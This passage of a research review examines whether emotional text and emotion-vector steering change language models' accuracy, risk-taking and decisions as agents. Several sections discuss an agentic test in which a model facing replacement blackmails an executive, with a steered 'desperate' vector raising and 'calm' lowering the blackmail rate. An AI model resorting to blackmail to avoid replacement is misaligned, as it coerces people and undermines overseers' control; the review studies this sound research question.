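The experiment shows that activity along an emotion vector can change a serious decision by a model acting as an agent, but not that an irrelevant document can. The threat of replacement is part of the situation Alex must respond to, so desperation about it would be integral emotion. The emails also contain distress that looks incidental. The executive begs a colleague to keep quiet about the affair, and the "desperate" vector is active while the model reads his plea. But the steering results can't establish whether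 the plea contributed to the blackmail. Testing that would require a matched neutral version of his email.

### Whether the activity persists

If emotional activity ended completely with the emotional passage, carry-over would be hard to explain. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as mostly "local", meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. They found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the activity of the Assistant, the character the model plays when it answers users. In the blackmail runs, activity along the "desperate" vector returned to normal once the model resumed writing ordinary emails.

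They also tried to build a probe for a character's longer-lasting emotional state. Hollowell recounts that the probe failed its checks because the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and it barely activated on natural documents. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these probes don't detect, for example as a combination of several directions.

Some emotional context does persist into later text. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then described an anniversary party in identical words. While the model processed the description of the party, its early layers showed almost no difference between the two versions, but in the late layers the "happy" vector remained somewhat more active in the "really good" version. The difference was especially large just before the model's reply.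 This happened over a couple of sentences, and the model may have kept the information because a troubled marriage is relevant to advice about an anniversary party.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tracked emotion over longer stretches in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B. They trained a classifier to identify the emotion in a user's message from the model's activations during its reply, and tested it up to 400 tokens into the reply. Traces of anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded sooner. But a reply to an angry person may be soothing throughout, so the classifier could be detecting the reply's tone. A classifier can also detect information that the model never uses. Zhang and Zhong showed that traces last, but they studied single exchanges with no later decisions, so they did not test whether the traces affect an unrelated choice.

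Emotional carry-over in a model would probably work differently from a mood that outlasts its cause. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that attention lets a model retrieve the emotional representations at earlier tokens whenever they are relevant. This is closer to the mood-congruent memory account of human emotion, in which retrieved memories shift a judgement, than to the account in which people consult their current feelings. An old email could therefore have no influence for fifty steps and then affect a decision about something similar.

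### Whose emotion the model represents

An agent that reads a furious complaint should represent the customer as angry without becoming more aggressive itself. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether a model keeps the two apart, using eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. In one, a user is sure that several weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The activity of emotion vectors at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11), and the "loving" vector rose before every reply, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

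The model can therefore distinguish its own character's emotion from the user's. However, the researchers chose messages that called for the two emotions to differ, so the low correlation between them doesn't show how distinct they are in ordinary use. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). High activity while the agent reads may only mean that it has understood the text, so an experimenter looking for carry-over should measure the vectors just before the agent acts.

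A model can keep people's emotions separate while using the same vector for each person. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active for the executive as the model read his emails, then for Alex as it wrote about having only seven minutes left. If attention carried the executive's desperation into the later decision without information about whose it was, that desperation could push the model in the same direction as Alex's own. This is a plausible mechanism for carry-over, but the experiments on users and replies suggest that the model often avoids this confusion.

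### From steering to ordinary reading

Steering might produce effects that no document could. A strength of 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as a typical activation, which seems large because the activation also has to encode grammar, topic and everything else about the text. But we can't tell from this number how far an alarming email would move the activation in the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a more informative scale, on which a strength of 1 equals the average gap between two kinds of text. If the gap were measured between an emotional email and a neutral one, a researcher could steer by the same amount that reading the emotional email moves the activation.

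Emotional writing measurably shifts a model's activations. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell compared stories about each of 171 emotions with ordinary text. The stories' activations were further along the corresponding emotion vector by a median of about two standard deviations, and by at least one for every emotion. These figures come from a different model and use a different scale, so they can't show whether Anthropic's steering was within the natural range.

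Mishra and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. Only a finite number of texts fit into a model's context, so text can produce only a finite set of activations within a continuous space. They prove that, under realistic assumptions about how developers train models, adding a steering vector to one of these activations results, with probability one, in an activation that no text can produce.

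The proof covers only exact matches, so it would count an activation as unreachable even if it were a millionth of a unit from a reachable one and the model behaved almost identically. The paper's experiments are more relevant here, because a search in three open models found no prompts that came close to reproducing steered activations. But a different activation might still lead to the same decision. So when steering a model toward "desperate" leads it to blackmail, that isn't evidence that a desperate email would have the same effect, nor is the theorem evidence that it wouldn't.

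Strong steering can also damage a model. Jeong steered nine models of up to 3 billion parameters, and an independent classifier detected the intended shift in emotion in 37 of 40 comparisons. But at the highest strength, Llama 3.2 3B produced incoherent text and Gemma 3 1B repeated the same words. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering also varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. General damage can't easily explain the blackmail results, because "desperate" and "calm" moved the rate in opposite directions.

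What the "desperate" vector represents is less clear. Desperate people are usually running out of time or options, so the vector might encode that situation rather than the emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises this alternative in its title. The distinction matters for carry-over, because an emotion could spread from a stranger's bankruptcy to an unrelated purchase, whereas a representation of running out of time should matter mainly when the agent's own task is short of time. On either reading, the results don't imply that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress.

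A spike in an emotion vector's activity at a single token is an unreliable sign of emotional content. Hollowell found that for about 53% of the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, the token with the strongest activity was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The vectors did pick out emotional passages as a whole, so averages over a passage are more trustworthy than a peak at one token.

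### Other models

Several groups have looked for the same structure in other models. They usually compare the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and the direction along which they differ second most with ratings of how intense it is (arousal). Hollowell repeated Anthropic's procedure on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller assistant models and had each write its own set of stories.

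| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.41 |

The distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions appears in all four models. The last two rows make the smaller models look somewhat better by comparison, because they give the best result from any layer, while the first two give the result from one layer about two-thirds of the way through. Intensity appears less reliably. In the small models, the result depended on which model had written the stories, and Hollowell didn't count it as replicated because it appeared only with the full list of emotions and in later layers.

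Gemma 2 27B has much of this structure without assistant training, so models probably acquire it by learning to predict human writing. Assistant training then changes how active the vectors are. Anthropic reports that it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Sonnet 4.5 and "enthusiastic" less active. Two versions of the same model could therefore react differently to the same distressing document.

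Jeong's results seem to conflict with these. In the small models, no pair of opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, had vectors pointing in opposite directions, and Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method doesn't work well in models that small. The difference may instead come from how the vectors were calculated. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average of all the emotions, which makes the vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must point in partly opposite directions in any model. Jeong subtracted an average for neutral text, so every vector still includes whatever all emotional stories have in common, which makes the vectors look more alike.

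There is less evidence about behaviour in other models. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reproduced both the changing-numbers test and the correlation between emotions and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, a company's own report, repeated the blackmail scenario with Gemma 4 31B, which used blackmail in 86% of runs without steering. Adding emotion vectors changed that rate only modestly. The "desperate" vector could raise it by at most 14 points, but "calm" had plenty of room to lower it, so the large effects in Claude may not generalise.

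## Emotional documents and prompts: effects on accuracy

Steering adds an emotion directly to a model's activity, whereas an agent would normally encounter emotion in what it reads. Researchers have tested the effects of emotional text by putting it before a question and checking whether the answer changes. The first of these studies used psychiatric questionnaires, and later ones used tests with known correct answers. In all of them, the models answered single questions without using tools or building on earlier steps, so none of the studies tested an agent.

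### Anxiety questionnaires

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety in people. Respondents rate its 21 statements about worries or bodily tension from "almost never" to "almost always". Six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1, gave consistent answers when the researchers reordered the options and reworded the statements. The researchers then put a paragraph of about 100 words, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, before each statement. The anxious paragraphs described something as making the model anxious, and the neutral ones described a fact, such as the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher for anxiety after the anxious paragraphs than after the neutral ones.

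The paper also claims that anxious prompts make models more biased. Its test used questions that don't contain enough information to answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on Uber, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers counted either of the other answers as biased, even "the grandson", so the test measures willingness to guess as well as prejudice.

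Neutral paragraphs, such as one about cookies, increased biased answers about as much as anxious ones did. In the researchers' regression, an anxious paragraph raised the log-odds of a biased answer by 0.62 compared with no paragraph, and a neutral one raised them by 0.71, so each roughly doubled the odds. The questionnaire score had a small additional effect of 0.08 per unit (p = 0.02), which is the only evidence in the analysis that anxiety itself mattered. Adding one unit of this effect to the anxious figure gives 0.70, close to the neutral figure. Without the neutral condition, the whole effect would have appeared to come from emotion.

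In GPT-4 and Claude 1, biased answers didn't increase with the anxiety score. OpenAI has acknowledged accidentally including the benchmark in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 may have memorized the answers.

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used longer and more distressing texts. The researchers gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 a different anxiety questionnaire, which asks how the respondent feels right now and is scored from 20 to 80. Without any other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which in a person would count as little or no anxiety. When a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, came before each item, the average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. The average was lowest after a car accident (61.6) and highest after a military trauma (77.2). When a relaxation exercise followed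 the trauma, the average fell to 44.4, still about 44% above the original score. A neutral text about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any of the trauma accounts.

### Why these scores aren't evidence about decisions

A high score shows that the trauma account changed the model's answers to questions about anxiety. But the answers could describe the narrator, because a language model continues text, and "very much so" is a likely continuation of "I am tense" after a first-person account of an ambush. The questionnaire is useful for people because anxious people also behave differently in other ways. Researchers have to establish separately whether a model's score is linked to its behavior.

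There is some reason to doubt that models' questionnaire scores show how they will behave. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a questionnaire about how people generally feel, which is supposed to be stable, yet one paragraph changed most models' scores. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported personality traits didn't consistently predict what they did in later tasks. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) considered whether the problem was using questionnaires designed for people. He wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests, and compared the models' answers with people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

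These studies measured lasting traits, but a temporary state might predict behaviour better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier studies asked about broad traits and gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions. A model that answers a specific question and then makes a decision in the same context might be more consistent. However, Ben-Zion and colleagues didn't include a decision, and they leave the effect on tasks such as medical decision-making to later work. Coda-Forno and colleagues did compare scores with behaviour, and found the link of 0.08 mentioned earlier.

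### One emotional sentence

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* measured accuracy instead of using the questionnaire. The researchers had GPT-4o write a sentence of five to eight words for each question, expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. They put the sentence before the question and left everything else unchanged. For instance, a multiple-choice question about saving for a vacation might begin "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks.

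| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of the emotional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | At most 0.45 points in either direction |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | Very small |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about short passages | Small, but somewhat larger than the first two |
| OpenBookQA | Common-sense multiple choice | Mostly small losses |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied, difficult reasoning | Occasional losses with particular emotions |
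| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | Largest spread, with no consistent direction |

The 0.45 points on GSM8K amount to about six problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, which the researchers tested only on GSM8K, was more sensitive, losing 1.8 points with an angry sentence and 1.6 with a surprised one.

Results varied most on SocialIQA, which asks what someone in a story wants, feels or will do next. The researchers suggest that an emotional sentence is more likely to affect this kind of reasoning because a frightened speaker is a plausible part of a social situation but is irrelevant to a sum. A simpler explanation may be that social questions can have several reasonable answers, so the model may only slightly prefer one, and a small influence can change its choice. If the first explanation is right, emotional text should mainly affect an agent's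 dealings with people, but if the second is right, it could affect any close decision.

Stronger wording made little difference. On MedQA, the researchers compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions. Accuracy fell slightly for some combinations of model and emotion and stayed flat or recovered for others. But adding "extremely" is a very mild way to increase emotional intensity.

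Accuracy also did not seem to depend on who wrote the emotional sentences. Four graduate students wrote sentences for 250 MedQA questions, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with theirs as with GPT-4o's. The students' sentences were milder ("I'm really worried about this medical situation"), and only 219 of the questions could be scored, so a difference of a few points might not have shown up.

The near-zero averages could hide larger effects on individual questions. If anger helps with some questions and hurts with others, overall accuracy barely changes. To test this, the researchers trained a small program, EmotionRL, to choose the emotion for each question. It matched or beat the average result of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks they used. They take this as evidence that the effects on individual questions aren't just noise, but the comparison doesn't show that, because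 a program that had only learned which single emotion worked best on a benchmark would also beat the average of all six.

Short additions also had little effect in another experiment. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added emotional phrases to questions from a test of whether models flatter users, and accuracy changed by less than 2% in every category.

### Factual questions about emotional passages

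Agents encounter emotion more often in the documents they read than in a sentence placed before a question. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common emotional documents are by running an emotion classifier on 10 million web pages. Most were neutral or happy, with a long tail of other emotions. The classifier split each page into overlapping windows and gave the whole page the label of the window it was most confident about, so one angry paragraph could make a long, otherwise neutral page count as angry. This would overstate how emotional the average page is, but it may be the right measure for an agent, because a single paragraph is enough to put the emotion in the agent's context.

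They then tested whether a passage's tone affects answers to factual questions about it. They took passages from old books on Project Gutenberg, sorted them into eight emotional categories and a neutral one, and had three large models write 1,600 short-answer questions for each category. For example, a passage that calls eating raw meat disgusting comes with the question of what civilized people find disgusting. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, first as released and then after further training on this kind of material. The last column shows how often human annotators' answers matched the reference answers in a sample of up to 75 questions per category.

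| Tone of passage | Average words | Model as released | After further training | Human match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 177 | 48% | 58% | 47% |
| Excited | 59 | 39% | 55% | 47% |
| Sarcastic | 51 | 39% | 50% | 40% |
| Disgusted | 44 | 38% | 49% | 41% |
| Happy | 77 | 36% | 45% | 42% |
| Surprised | 48 | 36% | 54% | 39% |
| Fearful | 57 | 34% | 47% | 49% |
| Sad | 70 | 34% | 49% | 45% |
| Angry | 49 | 31% | 42% | 37% |

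The model scored 17 points lower on angry passages than on neutral ones, a far larger difference than any emotional sentence produced. But each tone comes with different passages and questions, so we can't attribute the gap to tone. The neutral passages are also two to four times as long. People did worst on the angry passages too, which suggests that those questions were harder. Difficulty doesn't explain the result for fearful passages, on which people did slightly better than on neutral ones and the model did 14 points worse, although the human samples are small. The model also scored 12 points lower on happy passages than on neutral ones, so the cause of the differences wasn't specific to distress.

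Reichman and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, calculating features such as how far back it reaches and how concentrated it is. A classifier using only these features identified the emotion of a passage 86% of the time. Excited passages were associated with widely spread attention, and sad or surprised passages with attention to nearby words. Another classifier used the features to predict whether the model would answer correctly and scored 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model tended to answer correctly when attention from the words of the answer was concentrated on a few other tokens.

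Both results are correlations across different passages, so they don't show that emotion causes errors by changing attention. Attention has more room to spread out in longer passages, and a confusing passage might scatter attention and cause errors whatever its tone. To separate tone from these other differences, the researchers would have to measure attention on the same passage rewritten in several tones.

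Their training remedy does use such rewrites. The idea is that the model may represent a passage's emotion however it likes, as long as the emotion doesn't change how it represents everything else. During training, the model sees two emotional versions of the same passage. The method takes each activation *h*, subtracts the average activation *μ*, and removes the part that lies along the emotional directions, which are the columns of *V*:

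$$h_{\text{out}} = (I - VV^{\top})(h - \mu)$$

Training then penalises any difference between the two versions of $h_{\text{out}}$, as well as wrong answers. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the average is zero, and the second number measures the emotional direction. If a calm version of a passage gives (3, 4) and a frightened one gives (3, 6.5), both become (3, 0) and there is no penalty for a difference. If the frightened version gives (3.5, 6.5), the remaining difference of 0.5 means that emotion has affected something else, and training reduces that difference.

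For three small models trained on neutral questions, the method improved accuracy by about 3 points on average compared with ordinary training. But when the models were trained and tested on the emotional passages from Project Gutenberg, they did worse with the method than with ordinary training. Llama scored 44.6% instead of 49.9%, and the other two had similar or larger losses. The method also often helped with neutral text, which has no emotional interference to remove, so some of its benefit probably comes from practice with varied wording.

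### Rewriting the whole problem

*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) is the best evidence that emotional tone has more than a slight effect on accuracy. Dokme, Reichman and Heck rewrote whole problems in an emotional style while keeping every number and relationship, whereas Zhao's team at Harvard had added a sentence. In one example, a question about exam grades becomes a rant by a student who calls his teacher a jerk and wants to know what he needs on the final. They made 5,400 pairs of neutral and emotional versions from 900 problems in arithmetic and science, and tested eighteen models, from very small ones to frontier models. The emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Rewriting the problems without emotion caused no such loss, and turning the emotional versions back into neutral ones recovered most of the lost accuracy.

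This is much better controlled than the comparison of Gutenberg passages, because both versions have the same answer. It also suggests another explanation for a result in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, which tested rewording GSM8K problems as well as adding sentences to them. The reworded versions lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, and surprise lowered it the most in all four models. The researchers attributed the drop to the rewording. Since plain rewording was harmless in *TEMPER*, the emotional style may have caused some of the drop, unless the rewording also damaged some of the problems.

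The drop could also come from the student's irrelevant remarks rather than his emotion, since such remarks are known to hurt models' arithmetic. A plain paraphrase controls for the change of wording but not for these remarks, unless it contains just as many. Turning the rant back into a neutral problem would remove both the remarks and the anger, so it couldn't separate their effects. A fairer control would be a calm message with a similar number of irrelevant remarks.

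Intensity mattered more here than on MedQA. When Dokme and colleagues made the rewrites more intense, the accuracy loss rose from 2.8 to as much as 17.5 points, even counting only problems whose mathematics was unchanged. Many more of the rewrites changed the mathematics at that intensity, so the main results use milder ones.

Research on warm-sounding models shows how easily a missing control can mislead. Earlier work found that training a model to sound warm made it less accurate. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same conversations without rewriting them to sound warm, and accuracy often fell as much or more. Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original conversations, but rose to 41% after training on the warm versions. The study changed the tone of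 a model's replies instead of what it read, but both kinds of experiment need a matched control.

### Accuracy and choice

The Harvard researchers conclude that emotional tone is usually a weak disturbance. That seems correct for a short outburst before a question with one right answer. But accuracy and choice are different outcomes, so this result does not show that emotional text has little effect on decisions.

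Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. A choice, such as whether to take a sure saving or a larger but risky one, may have no answer that a benchmark could mark as correct. The human experiments on incidental emotion mostly measured choices and judgements of this kind. If fear makes a person prefer a safe bet, that doesn't mean it has made them worse at arithmetic.

Tests with one right answer can miss an effect that would matter in a close choice. Suppose a passage lowers the log-odds of an option, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.5, where *p* is the probability that the model picks it. A probability of 95% would fall by 3 points, to 92%, while a probability of 50% would fall by 12 points, to 38%.

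Under this model, the largest change on GSM8K among the three main models, 0.45 points, would correspond to a still small shift of about 2.5 points in an evenly balanced choice. A loss of 2 to 10 points from a starting accuracy of 95%, as in *TEMPER*, would correspond to a shift of 9 to 27 points. These figures are only a rough guide. A model is nearly certain about most questions in a benchmark and unsure about a few, so a change in its average accuracy can reflect a larger effect than this calculation suggests. But a rant that makes a model lose track of a calculation needn't make it more cautious or more willing to take risks.

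That second possibility affects how to interpret *TEMPER* and the Gutenberg results. In people, incidental emotion shifts choices in a direction that depends on the emotion, whereas a drop in accuracy shows only that something interfered. If an agent makes more arithmetic errors after reading an angry complaint, that is a real problem, but a long, confusing complaint might cause the same one.

Accuracy can also stay the same while a model's choices change systematically. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and an alarming article makes it switch to the more cautious answer on 20 of them. If 10 of those switches correct an error and the other 10 introduce one, its accuracy is unchanged. To detect the change, a researcher would have to count how many answers changed and in which direction.

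The emotional sentences were also a weak and slightly odd stimulus. They were at most eight words long, and GPT-4o was told to make them express the speaker's feelings about the assistant solving the problem. A user who says they are terrified of making the wrong decision gives the model a reason to be careful, so the emotion isn't clearly incidental. An agent that processes complaints may instead read pages of distress unrelated to its next task. Ben-Zion and colleagues used longer texts but measured only questionnaire answers, and Reichman and colleagues asked about the emotional passage itself. None of these experiments put a long distressing document before an unrelated question and compared it with a matched neutral control.

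## Risk-taking: a gambling task, alarming news and risky life decisions

Psychologists often study risky choices with the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game whose odds players learn by winning and losing money. The task suits AI agents because each choice depends on the results of earlier ones. Ho and colleagues had language models play it after an emotional scene, which is one of the most direct tests of whether incidental emotion changes an agent's risk-taking.

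### The card game

A player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare, larger | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | +$250 |

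Ten cards from A or B bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, while ten from C or D bring in $500 and cost only $250. Nobody tells the player this. Researchers track how well someone has worked it out with the net score:

$$\text{net score} = (\text{cards from C and D}) - (\text{cards from A and B})$$

Researchers usually calculate the score for each block of 20 cards, so it runs from −20 to 20. Switching one choice from a bad deck to a good one adds 2 points. A low score can mean that a player is drawn to big payouts or that they haven't learned which decks are bad, so the score doesn't separate appetite for risk from learning.

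De Vries and colleagues (2008) found that mood affects how people play, but only briefly. Before the game, they showed 52 students either a funny clip from *The Muppet Show* or a sad one from *Schindler's List*. In block 2 (cards 21 to 40), the happy students had an average net score of 6.17 and the sad students 1.43 (d = 0.61). In a computerised repeat with 32 students, the block 2 averages were 3.55 for the happy students and −1.71 for the sad ones. Mood made no significant difference in block 1, when everyone was guessing, and the sad students did better in the last block of the repeat. De Vries and colleagues think that players get a gut feeling about the bad decks before they can explain it, and that happy people trust such feelings more. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so the results don't show whether happiness improved scores or sadness lowered them.

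### Language models play the game

Ho and colleagues adapted this design for four small open models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model wrote about 100 words on an imagined scene that would give it a certain emotion, without naming the emotion. This scene replaced the film clip. In one angry scene, a friend loses their job to someone who has contributed nothing, and the employer makes a sarcastic remark. The researchers then set up a conversation in which a user asks the model how it feels, the model answers with its scene, and the game begins.

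The scene stays in the context throughout the game and has nothing to do with the decks, so any emotional effect would be carry-over. But the model presents the scene as its own experience, which is more like an actor getting into character than an agent reading a stranger's complaint. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion about 95% of the time, which confirms that the text was emotional but not that it put the models into any lasting state.

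Each model played as three kinds of agent. The simplest, Query, is given a list of its past choices and their results in every round. ReAct also writes out brief reasoning before it acts. Reflexion keeps a short memory of lessons and rewrites it as the game goes on. Its learning curve came closest to people's. All three are agents because they choose, read the result and choose again, although they can only pick a deck. The researchers shuffled the deck labels between games because the models favoured certain letters. Shuffling also kept a model from winning just by recalling from psychology papers that C and D are the good decks.

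On average, emotion made no clear difference. The detailed tests compared games played after an angry scene with games played without a scene. The researchers chose anger because its scenes were the most consistent and also fairly strong. For each of the twelve combinations of model and agent, they tested four outcomes: net score in block 1, net score in block 2, net score in both blocks together, and profit. Two of the 48 comparisons were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance.

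These tests provide little evidence about whether models differ from the students in De Vries's experiments, because those students were happy or sad, not angry. A game without a scene is also not a matched neutral control. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph about cookies increased biased answers as much as an anxious one did, so even a clear difference in these tests might not have been due to anger.

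### What the null result can rule out

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result if an effect of a certain size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power increases with the size of the effect and the number of runs. With *n* runs in each of two groups, the smallest effect that a standard test detects 80% of the time is roughly:

$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

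The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the target of 80%. Ho and colleagues used 18 runs per condition, for which the formula gives 0.93, or about 0.95 after a correction for small samples, which is a very large effect. If anger affected the agents as much as the film clips affected De Vries's students (d = 0.61), 18 runs per condition would detect it only about 43% of the time. An effect of 0.3, the average for induced fear in people, would be detected 14% of the time.

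Ho and colleagues improved on this somewhat by pairing each angry game with a calm one that had the same payoffs and deck order, which helps if paired games tend to turn out alike. They calculated that their tests could detect differences between 1.2 and 8.0 points in a block's net score, depending on the model and agent. By that calculation, the tests on most of the Query and ReAct agents would have detected a difference as large as the one between happy and sad people, about 5 points.

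But most of those figures match the variation in block 1, when the agents have barely begun to learn, whereas mood mattered for people in block 2. Based on the paper's p-values for that block, a difference between the Reflexion agents would have had to be roughly 8 to 16 points to reach significance. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the human one in the agents that learn most like people.

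The most sensitive test isn't good evidence on whether anger disrupts learning either, because the agent, Qwen2.5-7B in the ReAct design, didn't learn from its losses even without the angry scene. Without the scene, its net score in both blocks of every game and its profit were exactly zero, as they would be if it simply took turns among the four decks. The test was sensitive because these results varied so little that even a tiny change would have stood out.

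Some of the non-significant differences were large. Anger lowered the block 2 score of Qwen2.5-7B as a Query agent by 5.9 points (p = 0.11), which is more than the difference between happy and sad people. Anger also lowered profit in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average change across all 12 was a drop of about 6% of the starting loan. If anger had no effect and the combinations were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the combinations share models, so they aren't fully independent, and this is only weak evidence that anger lowers profit.

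The researchers conclude that there is "no stable average effect", which describes GPT-oss-20b better than Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, anger lowered the combined score for the first two blocks by 4 to 5 points in all three agent designs. None of those differences was significant on its own, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

### Anger and early commitment

After finding no general pattern, Ho and colleagues measured lock-in, the first round in which an agent begins a run of three identical choices. With the angry scene, Qwen2.5-7B as a Query agent locked in about 11 rounds earlier (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003), whereas GPT-oss-20b in the same design locked in later (d = +0.85).

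The number of different decks the Query agents tried in their first ten rounds followed a similar pattern. Anger reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B (d = −0.87) and Qwen3-4B (d = −0.85) but increased it in GPT-oss-20b (d = 0.33) and Llama 3.1 8B (d = 0.56). Trying fewer decks didn't reliably lead to worse choices in block 2.

The researchers chose these measures after seeing that the averages were flat, and with enough measures something will look significant by chance. Even so, anger probably did make Qwen2.5-7B lock in early, since a p-value of 0.0003 would remain significant after correcting for several dozen comparisons. The evidence that anger delayed GPT-oss-20b is much weaker. With 18 runs per group, a d of 0.85 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015 in an unpaired test, and about one in six sets of twelve comparisons would include at least one result that strong by chance.

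The researchers also describe angry agents as less sensitive to penalties. When GPT-oss-20b chose mostly bad decks in block 1 as a Reflexion agent, it recovered less in block 2 if it had started with the angry scene. The other models showed no significant effect of this kind. To find out why, the researchers fitted a simple model of the agent's choices:

$$P(\text{deck } d) \propto \exp(\beta \mu_d + \gamma \sigma_d)$$

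Here $\mu_d$ is the agent's average net result from deck *d*, and $\sigma_d = 1/\sqrt{n_d + 1}$, where $n_d$ is the number of cards it has drawn from that deck, so $\sigma_d$ shrinks as the agent draws more cards. A high β means that past results strongly guide the agent's choices, and a high γ means that it favors decks it knows little about.

Suppose an agent has drawn equally often from two decks, one averaging a gain of $25 per card and the other a loss of $25. If β is 0.02, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose the better deck as the worse one. If β is 0.01, it is 1.6 times as likely. In GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion, anger lowered β in rounds 21 to 30. Because $\mu_d$ includes both gains and penalties, the lower β suggests that the agent made less use of feedback in general. Anger also raised γ between rounds 20 and 40, so the agent was more drawn to unfamiliar decks. This would be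 surprising if anger simply made it stop exploring.

### Telling a model to be afraid

Prompts that assign an emotion can have much larger effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3-4B choices between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The model reasoned before answering, but it made single choices without tools or feedback. Without an emotional prompt, it usually took whichever option was worth more on average. When prompted with fear, it rejected almost all gambles, whatever the odds. When prompted with anger, it took some gambles that were worth less on average than the sure sum.

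The directions of the effects match the best-known human findings on fear and anger, but a frightening film doesn't make people refuse every bet. The paper's example of the model's reasoning suggests that the model is playing a frightened person. In the example, it concludes that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. A model trained on text about the psychology of fear can predict what a frightened person is supposed to choose.

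Steering the model's activations shifted its choices less than prompting did. The steered model still gambled more often as the gamble improved, as frightened people presumably would. Sadness makes people less reluctant to bet on unknown odds. Steering the model toward sadness had the same effect, but prompting for sadness made it slightly more reluctant.

Ho's models had no instruction to act on their scenes, which may be one reason their average results barely changed. The tasks also differed. The idea that frightened people take the safe option is enough to determine an answer when the odds are stated, but not when a model must pick from four unfamiliar decks. If this is right, strong effects in one-off gambles are a poor guide to what an agent will do over a long task.

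### Distressed users and risky life decisions

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models as advisers rather than agents. Its three simulated users each want to leave a steady job for a badly planned alternative. One wants to write full-time with about 500 followers and $75 a month in income, another to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, and the third to emigrate without a job or visa plan.

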